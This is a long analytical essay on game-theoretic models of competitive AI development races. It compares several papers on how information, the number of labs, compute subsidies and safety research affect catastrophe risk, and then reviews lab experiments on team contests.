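If every lab knows the others' capabilities, the leader only has to move fast enough to deter the second lab from overtaking. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* (delta) and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second lab would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, and winning would then be worth that same amount to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second lab a reason to overtake. The average lead is 1/6, which gives a safety of 1/3 and a risk of 67 percent.

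| What each lab knows | Two labs, *μ* = 0.5 | Five labs, *μ* = 0.5 | Two labs, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 86% | 19% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 23% |

Comparisons between these percentages are more informative than the values themselves, which aren't forecasts and depend on *μ*, as the last column shows. The risk falls when capability matters more, because labs gain less from cutting corners. It also falls when enmity is lower. With two labs and *μ* = 0.5, halving *e* to 0.25 lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent when all capabilities are known, and to zero when none are. More labs usually raise the risk, except when labs know only their own capability and *μ* is high. In that case, going from two labs to five at *μ* = 5 lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent, because only weak labs take risks and a weak lab is unlikely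 to beat four others.

### Why information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues present their result as an example of what Bostrom calls an "information hazard", meaning true information that causes harm by spreading. A lab that knows nothing sets its safety for the average race, while a leader that knows the gap sets it for the actual race and chooses almost no safety in a near tie. In the two-lab example, a leader that knows the gap is safer than an ignorant lab only if its lead exceeds 0.25, which happens in one race out of four.

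When each lab knows only its own capability, the risk rises for a different reason. Strong labs choose a safety level equal to two-thirds of their capability, so scores range from 0 to about 0.17 instead of spanning 0.5. Because the scores are closer together, a small cut in safety moves a lab past three times as many potential rivals. Even a lab with the highest possible capability therefore chooses a safety of only 0.33, compared with 0.5 when labs don't know even their own capability.

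The paper's abstract overstates the result in claiming that danger increases the more labs know. At *μ* = 0.5, the labs are safer knowing all capabilities than knowing only their own. In a two-lab race with enmity of 0.5, knowing all capabilities becomes more dangerous once *μ* passes about 1.67. When labs know only their own capability, a dangerous win requires every lab to be weak, which soon becomes very unlikely as *μ* rises, whereas when they know all capabilities, it requires only that the top two labs be close in capability.

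These results depend on the assumptions that the lab with even the smallest lead is certain to win and that only the winner's AI can do harm. Under the second assumption, even an excellent safety team at a losing lab makes no difference. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a working paper that preceded a 2024 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, challenges both assumptions.

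### When the loser's safety counts too

Emery and colleagues add luck to a two-lab version of the model and keep the rest of the setup. The race's decisiveness, *m*, determines how reliably the higher score wins. A lab with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at *m* = 5 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. In the original model *m* is infinite, so the higher score always wins. Emery and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if progress comes from scaling up known methods, and less decisive if nobody knows which algorithm will work.

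In most of their simulations, a less decisive race is safer, because cutting corners gives a lab less of an advantage, and the case for keeping capabilities secret is also weaker. With *μ* at 1.44 and *e* at 0.9, when *m* is above about 6, the race is more dangerous if labs know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Below that, it is safer. Labs that can see a wide gap between them add safety quickly as luck becomes more important, and only close rivals keep cutting corners. Labs that know only their own capability can't tell whether the gap is wide enough to relax. The race is still never more dangerous when labs know no capabilities at all than in either of these cases, but a real lab can hardly choose not to know how good its own models are.

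Their other change is to let the loser's safety affect the outcome. The chance of avoiding disaster becomes *w* times the winner's safety plus (1 − *w*) times the loser's. Where neither lab knows any capability and the smallest lead wins, each chooses

*s* = *μ*[*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)]/(2*e*).

At *w* = 1, each lab chooses a safety level of 0.5, as before. If both labs' safety counts equally (*w* = 1/2), each chooses 0.375, and the risk rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. In the first case, an extra unit of safety is worth 1/2 to a lab, because the lab wins half the time. In the second, the extra unit has only half the effect. It is worth 1/4 through the races the lab wins and 1/8 through those it loses, because the lab values a rival's success half as much as its own. The reward for winning is the same in both cases, so the lab gives up more safety to get it when *w* = 1/2.

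Emery and colleagues call this free riding between labs "moral hazard". When labs know their own capability, the risk rises further, because the loser is likely to be a weak lab that cut more corners. Emery and colleagues think *w* would be close to 1 if one lab found a sudden breakthrough and the others could copy its safe version. If progress is gradual, the losers also end up with powerful systems, and *w* is closer to 1/2. The gradual case seems to better describe labs that release similar models within months of each other.

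The formula is weak because it averages the labs' safety levels. If one lab has a safety of 0.9 and the other 0.1, equal weights give a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster. But if each lab's AI could independently cause a catastrophe for everyone, the safer lab couldn't offset the other's risk, and the chance of avoiding disaster would be only 9 percent (0.9 × 0.1).

### When the most reckless lab decides

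In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each lab decides how tightly to restrict its own system. Looser restrictions make the system more powerful, but beyond some level of power, which nobody knows in advance, a system triggers a catastrophe that ruins every lab. The danger therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions that any lab chooses (a weakest-link rule), not on an average across labs.

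All labs therefore choose the same level of restrictions. A lab with tighter restrictions than a rival would loosen them to the rival's level, because this would improve its chance of winning without making a catastrophe more likely. The lab that most wants to win determines which common levels are stable, because it has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further. The worst outcome, in which no lab has any restrictions, is always an equilibrium, since a lab that held back alone would fall behind without making a catastrophe less likely. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, following Hirshleifer's argument that people in weakest-link situations tend to settle on the best one.

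Even the safest equilibrium can be very dangerous. The chance of winning follows the same kind of formula as in Sheremeta's contests, except that Polborn first raises each lab's strength to a power *α* (alpha). At *α* = 3, a system 5 percent more powerful than its only rival wins 54 percent of the time. At *α* = 30 it wins 81 percent of the time. Let *π* be the prize for winning, on a scale where a catastrophe costs the lab 1. If risk grows in proportion to power, the risk in the safest equilibrium is

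1/[1 + *n*²(1 + *π*/*n*)/((*n* − 1)*απ*)].

Suppose the prize is 0.1, so that each lab fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win. With two labs, the risk is 6.7 percent at *α* = 3 and 42 percent at *α* = 30.

In both examples, the race is most dangerous with two labs. A small step ahead is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the lab however many others it ruins. With five labs, the formula gives risks of 4.5 and 32 percent, but it only ensures that no lab would gain from a small step. At those levels, one of the five labs would gain from a bigger jump in power. The lowest risks at which no lab would gain from any jump are about 4.7 and 38 percent, so five labs are safer than two by less than the formula implies.

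The conclusion depends on all the labs facing the same unknown threshold. If a given level of power is safe for one lab, it is safe for all, so a fifth lab adds no danger of its own. Real accidents can also come from one lab's mistake, such as a badly configured test environment. If each lab instead had an independent 4.7 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance for five labs would be above 20 percent, compared with 13 percent for two labs at 6.7 percent each. The labs might well choose differently in that case, but the result that more labs are safer could easily reverse.

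### When labs slow down without a regulator

In all the models so far, labs choose once and never see how their rivals respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two labs change speed at any moment. They start from Anthropic head Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research and institutions catch up. They ask when profit-seeking labs would do this without a government forcing them.

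Safety research moves a threshold forward at a steady speed *g*, on a scale where 1 is the fastest a lab can race. There is no danger while the more advanced lab is at or below the threshold. Once that lab is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both labs' profits. A lab's own progress raises its profits at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *b*.

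Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a lab's own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent, while safety research moves half as fast as the labs can. Each lab's profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and by 5 percent if both kept to the threshold. Racing therefore adds 5 points of growth, which makes it worthwhile for both labs if the annual risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant 4 percent. Fudenberg and Koh show that labs then can't sustain a joint slowdown, at least when their strategies depend only on the current state of the race.

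The general cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), or 5 percent a year in this example. A second cutoff is (1 − *g*)*a*, or 10 percent. Above it, even a leader whose rival never slows down would gain from slowing to the safe pace for a while, so endless racing by both labs is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing by both labs and slowing down by both labs are both stable. The labs would rather slow down together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In this range, a call like Amodei's might help just by changing what labs expect of each other.

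Labs thus restrain themselves most easily when the danger is greatest. But labs facing a 4 percent annual risk would still race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 33 percent. Fudenberg and Koh count only the labs' lost profits, so a lab that also cared about harm to the public would slow down at a lower level of risk. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) is more pessimistic. He argues that the race can stop only if labs themselves bear the cost of ruin, and proposes a minimum level of private liability to make waiting worthwhile.

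Faster safety research also favours restraint. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent, because labs at the safe pace would give up less growth. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a lab that develops a model internally can build up a lead before its rival sees the model and responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside labs, for example from the testing organisation METR, would shorten this delay. The effect of the delay depends on the risk. In the example, if labs discount future profits at 15 percent a year, a slowdown could be sustained despite a delay of more than four years when the annual risk is 7 percent, but not with a delay of three months when it is 5.1 percent.

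All of this rests on two assumptions that are hard to believe: that both labs can see the safe pace, and that the threshold moves at the same speed whatever they do. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists reportedly put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at slightly under three in a million, and Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". Two labs that disagree about where the threshold lies could each think the other was racing. Safety research also takes people and chips that labs could use for speed, so they partly choose how fast it advances.

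### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centres its model on how labs divide limited resources between speed and safety. The labs are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Putting resources into speed improves a lab's chance of getting there first, while putting them into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the lab's arrival.

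They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more labs, the labs put a larger share of it into speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the industry has 120 units of resources. Two labs with 60 each might use half for speed, leaving each with 30 for safety. Four labs with 30 each might use two-thirds for speed, leaving each with 10 for safety. The total used for speed rises from 60 to 80, and the winning lab has done a third as much safety work as it would have with two labs.

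The number of labs also affects whether a lab expects to gain by building AGI. Above a critical number, the expected value is negative, but the labs race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda gives the reason in an explanation published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe harms a lab whether or not it took part, so the lab may as well try to win. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to its builder and nothing to its rivals, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every lab, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. Building AGI is then worth −20 on average and watching a rival build it is worth −60, so each lab would prefer that all of them stop but doesn't want to stop alone.

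On this account, a lab's leaders can sincerely warn about AI while racing to build it. They may also want rules that bind every lab, since shared limits would ease the pressure to keep up. Mowshowitz reads this position into Anthropic's filing. UChicago Harris adds that a lab can sometimes gain by convincingly committing to slow down on its own, because its rivals should then slow down too.

The critical number also determines whether giving each lab more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives if there are fewer labs than the critical number, because each lab can put more into both speed and safety, but they raise that chance if there are more labs. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between a few labs more dangerous. Using this result to argue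 for or against such a limit would require knowing whether the number of labs today is above or below the critical number. That depends on how much the labs value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

The finding about more labs assumes a fixed pool of resources. In practice, a new lab often brings new investors, chips and staff, so a fifth lab does not necessarily take a fifth of what the other four had. It would still spread experienced safety researchers across more labs, and their number is hard to increase quickly. Some safety research also reaches other labs through publication and people changing jobs, which reduces the harm from dividing the pool.

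Polborn helped write both this paper and the one in which two labs are the worst case. Their results differ because they address different questions. In his own model, labs can loosen restrictions without spending anything, there is no budget to divide, and an extra lab brings no separate danger. The case for merging labs is stronger if safety depends on scarce people and computing power, and weaker if the main danger is one unknown limit that every lab approaches together.

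All these models except Fudenberg and Koh's assume a prize for coming first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes how big that prize is and argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race. The size of the prize matters because every result about labs sacrificing safety depends on how much better winning is than losing, and a lab's leaders can misjudge that difference.

### The staff the models leave out

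None of these models includes safety work. Labs choose a level of safety or restriction, or a split of resources, and get it. One way to add safety staff is to treat their capacity as a ceiling on the safety a lab can choose. In the race between two labs that know no capabilities, each lab chooses a safety of 0.5. If neither lab's staff could deliver more than 0.3, both labs would choose 0.3 and the risk would be 70 percent. Better staff would lower the risk until their capacity reached 0.5. Beyond that, the labs would still choose 0.5, so a team capable of 0.9 would make the outcome no safer than a team capable of 0.6.

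Good staff may also find ways to make a model equally safe in less time. Safety work then slows the labs less, which changes what they choose. They may use the gain for extra safety or extra speed, and Gan's calibrated race model is relevant to how they divide it between the two.

The models' numbers for enmity and the value of the prize also represent the attitudes of particular people. In Polborn's model, the lab that most wants to win determines how much risk everyone runs. Inside that lab, the chief executive, the board and the head of safety may value winning very differently, so the result depends on which of them has the final say. The models also assume that decision-makers calculate correctly under pressure, whether their lab is ahead or behind. Researchers can test this assumption on people, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026)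 does.

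## When a faster race cancels a safety team's gains

Suppose a safety team learns to do six weeks of testing in three. The lab's leaders can use the spare three weeks for more tests or release the model three weeks sooner. If they release sooner, the team has sped up the lab without making it safer.

The offset is the share of a safety gain that is lost because labs respond by moving faster or taking fewer precautions. If a team's work would cut the risk of a disaster from 10 to 6 percent at the old pace, but the lab speeds up and the risk ends up at 7 percent, the offset is 25 percent. If the risk ends up at 10 percent, the offset is 100 percent, and if it ends up at 11 percent, the team's work has increased the risk.

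Some people take more risks when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, this usually cancels only part of the equipment's benefit. Competition makes the problem worse for AI, because a lab that takes more risk may also overtake its rivals.

### Hazard, knowledge and the prize

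Gan's race model estimates how much a faster race offsets a safety team's gains. It covers three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the labs put half their compute into capability research and the period lasts 18 months.

The model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards. For example, twelve months at 1 percent each add up to 0.12, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent (1 − *e*^−0.12).

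Some of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and it continues for as long as the model exists. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

hazard = (danger of current models + danger of the current advance) × *e*^(−*S*).

If labs spend 5 percent of their compute on safety, a year of research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. But it also spends longer at each level, exposed to danger from the models it already has, so delay reduces the total risk only if the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra exposure raises it.

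The labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are tied. A catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each lab considers only its own loss.

Gan calculates that racing labs stop slowing down once another month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by less than 0.083. Most of that threshold, 0.075, reflects the lost chance of winning the prize. If a common rule set one pace for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, they would keep slowing down until another month cut cumulative hazard by less than 0.0025.

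Better safety work can speed up a race because of these thresholds. If safety research has already removed much of the danger, there is less left for another month of delay to remove. The benefit of waiting can then fall below 0.083 at the old pace, and the labs speed up.

### What more safety research achieves

Gan raises the share of compute that every lab gives to safety and calculates how fast the labs race as a result. The fourth column of the table isn't in the paper but follows from its equations.

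| Compute for safety | Compute for capability research in the race | Risk of catastrophe in the race | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Risk under a common rule on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would have cut the risk by 29 percentage points if the labs had kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it cuts the risk by only 21 points. In this scenario, the faster race cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, and the remaining improvement is still large.

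In the last row, safety and capability research use all the compute, leaving none for customers. The labs in the model would accept this because their payoffs don't include customer revenue during the takeoff period. A real lab needs revenue to pay its bills, which limits how much compute it can move into research and probably makes the offset smaller. But the labs in the model have no compute left to move at this point, and the offset might be larger if they did.

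Gan also tests making safety research more productive without giving it more compute, which is closer to what better staff would do. When each month of research adds 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace. But the labs increase research to 61 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26–34 percent of the safety gain.

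The labs also speed up if safety research becomes less productive. At three-quarters of the baseline productivity, they put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, because there is little point in waiting if they learn little in the meantime, and the risk is 89 percent. From there, a better safety team would slow the race. Raising productivity back to the baseline cuts the risk by 14 points, compared with 11 if the labs had put 50 percent of their compute into capability research throughout. In Gan's model, the offset therefore depends on how productive safety research was to begin with.

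The 4.1 percent risk under a common rule depends on an extreme slowdown, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for agreeing on a pace instead of hiring safety researchers. With 5 percent of compute going to safety, the rule cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute and stretches the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47 percent, not much lower than the 53.6 percent that labs reach by racing with a much larger safety share.

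A safety team might also persuade only its own lab to slow down. If one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share alone, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. Gan stresses that this reduction is only 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve. It is about the same as the reduction from raising the whole industry's safety share to 25 percent. However, few labs would agree to almost stop their research.

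Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. In the model, such audits can lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but the labs then race faster, which cancels part of the reduction. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

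All these results depend on scenario inputs, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model's labs did so, so the model isn't evidence that real labs race at that speed. Gan also ran a scenario in which the risk at full speed is 25 percent, but reported the offset only for the 75 percent scenario. The model's labs don't choose how much to spend on safety, so the offset includes the effect of faster research but not of cuts to the safety team.

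### Cheaper chips and subsidies

A lab can respond to cheaper chips in much the same way as to better safety research, by using them for safety, speed or both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when cheaper compute makes a race safer. In their model, a lab divides the compute it buys between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^*β*

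safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*.

The exponent *α* measures how quickly extra compute improves safety, *β* (beta) measures how quickly it improves performance, and *θ* (theta) measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance.

Doubling the compute for both purposes multiplies safety by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a lab that starts at 80 percent rises to 83 percent when *θ* is 0.5 but falls to 77 percent when *θ* is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a race between identical labs safer when *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more dangerous when it is above.

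Safety staff can change which side of that line the labs are on. In the second example the line is at 1, so cheaper compute is harmful. If researchers everywhere found safety methods that made better use of large amounts of compute, raising *α* to 0.8, the line would move to 1.6 and cheaper compute would help.

Jensen and colleagues also consider a government or cloud provider that offers cheap compute to just one lab. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, while a very large one can bring the risk close to zero, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can concentrate on safety. The second result assumes the lab cares only about winning. A lab that also wanted a powerful system for its own sake would keep trying to improve performance.

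If the labs differ in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often better to subsidise the one that would be harmed less. That lab is the less cautious of the two, and it would cut corners to keep up if its rival got the subsidy. Subsidising it instead eases the pressure on it, and the more cautious lab doesn't cut corners as much in response. But it can be better to subsidise the more cautious lab when it believes that safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster.

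Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of input values, and they haven't proved them mathematically. Their warning about small subsidies is still useful. Giving a careful lab more chips doesn't automatically improve safety, because the lab can use them to go faster and its rivals will respond.

### When caution gets cheaper

The extension below adds safety teams to Armstrong and colleagues' race model to give a rough idea of how safety staff might change the race. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a result from their paper.

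In the version of the race where labs know each other's capabilities, a lab's score is *c* − *s*, its capability minus its safety. Let the score instead be *c* − *ks*, where *k* is the speed a lab loses for each unit of safety. A safety team that can test a model in half the time lowers *k*.

Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*/*k*, and winning is then worth about that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the labs. The follower stays out of the way if

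*s* − *Δ*/*k* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ *Δ*/(*ke*).

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.40 if *k* is 1 and 0.50 if *k* falls to 0.8 for both labs. The leader gives up 0.40 units of progress for safety in both cases (1 × 0.40 and 0.8 × 0.50), so the race is as fast as before. The offset is therefore zero, and the whole improvement goes into safety.

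The result changes if the labs' teams differ. Let *k*₁ be the leader's cost and *k*₂ the follower's. The follower now has to cut its safety to just under (*k*₁*s* − *Δ*)/*k*₂ to overtake. Setting this equal to (1 − *e*)*s* gives

*s* = *Δ*/[*k*₁ − (1 − *e*)*k*₂].

| Whose cost falls from 1 to 0.8 | Leader's safety | Progress the leader gives up for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab's | 0.40 | 0.40 |
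| Both labs' | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Only the leader's | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Only the follower's | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A better safety team at the leading lab makes the race slower and safer, but a better team at the second lab makes the winner less safe. If the leading lab kept its safety at 0.40, the second lab could now overtake it with a safety of almost 0.25 instead of 0.20. That would be worth more to the second lab than the 0.20 it gets by letting the leading lab win, so the leading lab has to speed up to stay ahead.

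If the second lab's team publishes its method and the leader adopts it, safety rises from 0.33 to 0.50, but if the leader's team publishes, safety falls from 0.67 to 0.50. That fall is a weak argument for secrecy, because safety is still higher than it was before anyone had the method. The calculation also counts only the winner's safety. Publishing makes the second lab's systems safer too, which matters if they can also cause a disaster.

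In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race, safety research also raises the speed at which labs can advance without danger, so labs give up less by being cautious. Labs that keep to that speed go faster when the research improves without running extra risk, so a faster race doesn't always offset the safety gains. But even very fast safety research can't guarantee that both labs will slow down. If risk grows in proportion to how far the labs have passed the safe level, it can remain an equilibrium for both to race even when safety research advances almost as fast as the labs can.

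### When recklessness gets less dangerous

Some safety work helps even labs that take no precautions. Suppose researchers publish a training method that makes models better behaved by default, and every lab adopts it because it has no downside. If the method gives any AI a chance *a* of turning out well regardless of its lab's precautions, the leader's chance of success is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

With *k* at 1, the follower now stays out of the way if

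*a* + (1 − *a*)(*s* − *Δ*) ≤ (1 − *e*)[*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*].

Rearranging this shows that the follower has a reason to overtake if the leader's chance of success exceeds (1 − *a*)*Δ*/*e*. With the same lead and enmity as before, this limit is 0.40 when *a* is 0 and 0.36 when *a* is 0.1. If the leader had kept its safety at 0.40, the new method would have raised its chance of success to 0.46. Instead, its chance falls by 4 points, so the faster race offsets well over 100 percent of the 6-point gain.

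The method helps the follower most when it takes the greatest risks. Without the method, overtaking a leader with safety of 0.40 has a success chance of 0.20, no better than letting the leader win. With the method, overtaking has a success chance of 0.28, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.23. To keep the follower from overtaking, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.29.

This effect is limited because a leader with a lead of 0.2 can always keep its safety at 0.2. Even a follower that drops every precaution can't catch it. At that level, the leader's chance of success is *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.2, or 0.2 + 0.8*a*. The leader gets whichever is higher, this figure or 0.4(1 − *a*). As *a* increases, its chance of success falls until *a* reaches about 0.17, where it is 0.33, and then rises again. It exceeds the original 0.40 only when *a* is above 0.25, so a breakthrough smaller than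 that makes the race more dangerous.

Modeling Cooperation describes a similar pattern for a breakthrough that every company learns about. Competition can wipe out the benefit of small improvements, and total risk falls only once safety has become cheap enough. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that an improvement would raise total risk, because this requires restrictive assumptions. One is that the improvement helps at every level of performance, and another concerns how performance decides who wins. The illustration makes similar strong assumptions, since the free chance is available at every level of precaution and the lab with even the smallest lead is certain to win. The drop from 0.40 to 0.36 shows that competition can more than offset a safety gain, but it is poor evidence that this is likely.

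Modeling Cooperation also identifies a case with no offset. If labs are already developing AI as fast as they practically can, they can't respond to a safety improvement by speeding up, so the whole improvement reduces risk. The rise after 0.17 in the illustration happens for a similar reason, since the follower has no precautions left to drop. Safety work may therefore do the most good where labs care least about safety, because labs that already hold back have more room to respond by becoming less cautious. Anthropic delayed a training run over security concerns, which suggests that at least one lab is holding back to some extent.

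It is often hard to tell in advance whether a team's work will mainly make it easier for labs to be careful or make it less dangerous for them to be reckless. A faster test mainly helps careful labs, since a lab that skips testing gets nothing from it. A better default training method mainly reduces the danger from reckless ones. A monitor that catches misbehaving agents may do both, because it saves a careful lab's staff time and also gives a careless lab a reason to release sooner.

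### Whose effort changes the result

The aggregation rules from the theory of teams can now determine the speed cost, *k*. Suppose each lab has three safety staff with efforts of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and let *k* = 1 − 0.5*X*, where *X* is the team's result. Under best shot, *X* is 0.8 and the speed cost is 0.6. Under weakest link, *X* is 0.2 and the speed cost is 0.9. For total effort, let *X* be the mean so that it stays between 0 and 1. *X* is then about 0.47 and the speed cost is about 0.77.

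The table shows the leader's safety under each rule, and what happens when the person with the lowest effort doubles it to 0.4.

| Rule | Efforts of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 at both labs | The 0.2 rises to 0.4 at both labs | Only at the leader | Only at the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Total effort (mean) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weakest link | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

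In this race, the aggregation rule determines how much one person's extra effort matters. Extra effort by the least active person has no effect under best shot and the largest effect under weakest link. If the most active person at each lab went from 0.8 to 1 instead, the leader's safety would rise to 0.80 under best shot and stay at 0.44 under weakest link. Whether extra effort helps depends on the lab's position. Under weakest link, the same improvement by the least active person raises safety by 13 points at the leading lab and lowers it by 4 at the second.

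These figures hold everyone's effort fixed, but real colleagues would probably adjust to one another. The total-effort row is also unsuitable for questions about hiring because it uses the mean. A fourth person with an effort of 0.3 would lower the mean even though they would add to the total.

The table also assumes that the staff reduce what a lab gives up to be cautious. If they instead raise the chance of success a lab has without giving anything up, more effort can make the race more dangerous even when both teams improve equally. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.1 lowers the overall chance of success whether the improvement comes from one brilliant researcher or from twenty careful ones. The case for more safety staff therefore depends on what they will work on as well as how their efforts combine.

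### When customers pay for safety

The offset arises because safety slows a lab down. If customers prefer safer systems, this speed penalty is smaller. In the race above, a penalty of 0.4 at both labs would be low enough for the leader to be completely safe.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where safety helps companies compete. Several firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, buy access to the same language model. A firm loses money or reputation when its chatbot gives a bad answer, so making the chatbot safer lowers the firm's costs and takes sales from its competitors. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

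An AI lab, by contrast, sells the AI model, and Tsoy finds that such a provider may invest too little in safety because its fees don't fully reward it for the benefit its safety work brings to everyone else. Tsoy's economic model also covers only everyday errors such as toxic answers and unqualified legal advice. A travel agency can see how much these errors cost and pay for fewer of them, but it has little reason to pay for a lower risk of a catastrophe that would harm its competitors just as much.

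## Controlled experiments with competing teams and simulated AI races

In the models of teams and races, people work out what is best for them and then do it. Experimenters can test this assumption by paying people to play the same games. In some experiments, teams compete for a prize, and every bit of effort helps a team win. In others, individual players race each other and can go faster by being less safe.

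### What teams do under each rule

Sheremeta recruited 108 students at Purdue University for six sessions. Each session used one of three aggregation rules, and 36 students played under each rule. In every round, a computer formed new anonymous teams of three and randomly picked each team's strong member, the one who valued winning most. In 30 rounds, the members of both teams valued the prize at 60, 30 and 30. In another 30, one team had these values and the other had values of 90, 15 and 15.

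Each student got 60 francs per round, worth $1.20, and chose how many to spend on the team's chance of winning. They kept the rest and lost what they spent, even if the team won. Effort in this experiment therefore meant spending money rather than doing work, which leaves out skill, boredom and tiredness. The students earned $21 on average for about 70 minutes.

The table compares their average spending in the equal contests with each team's best equilibrium.

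| Rule | Strong member: predicted, actual | Each weak member: predicted, actual | Team's result: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 15, 18.9 | 0, 10.8 | 15, 40.5 |
| Best shot | 15, 15.2 | 0, 4.7 | 15, 19.9 |
| Weakest link | 7.5, 7.7 | 7.5, 7.0 | 7.5, 4.8 |

Under total effort, the theory predicted that weak members would spend nothing, but about 70 percent of their choices were above zero, and their teams spent almost three times the predicted amount. Since both teams did this, neither gained an advantage. Weak members made only 28 percent of their equilibrium profit. Strong members also overspent, but by the second half of the rounds their spending was close to the prediction.

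Sheremeta rules out attitudes to risk as an explanation for the overspending, because most of the students disliked risk, which should have made them spend less. He also rules out a dislike of unequal pay, because everyone earns the same in equilibrium. He thinks the most likely reason is that students identified with their team and treated its gains as their own. But a team that maximised its members' combined profit would have spent 30, not 40.5, and it would be odd for strangers to become so loyal in a single round. Students may also have spent more because they enjoyed winning or because the 60 francs were a gift. Members of a real safety team have more reason to be loyal, but they give up their own time, while the students spent money they had been given.

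Best-shot teams behaved much more as predicted. Weak members spent anything in only 28 percent of their choices, and the strong member made the team's highest effort about three-quarters of the time. Roughly a fifth of all spending was wasted because it was not the team's highest. Strong members spent nothing in 26 percent of their choices, compared with 12 percent under total effort. This fits the theory that the keenest person may leave the job to an active colleague.

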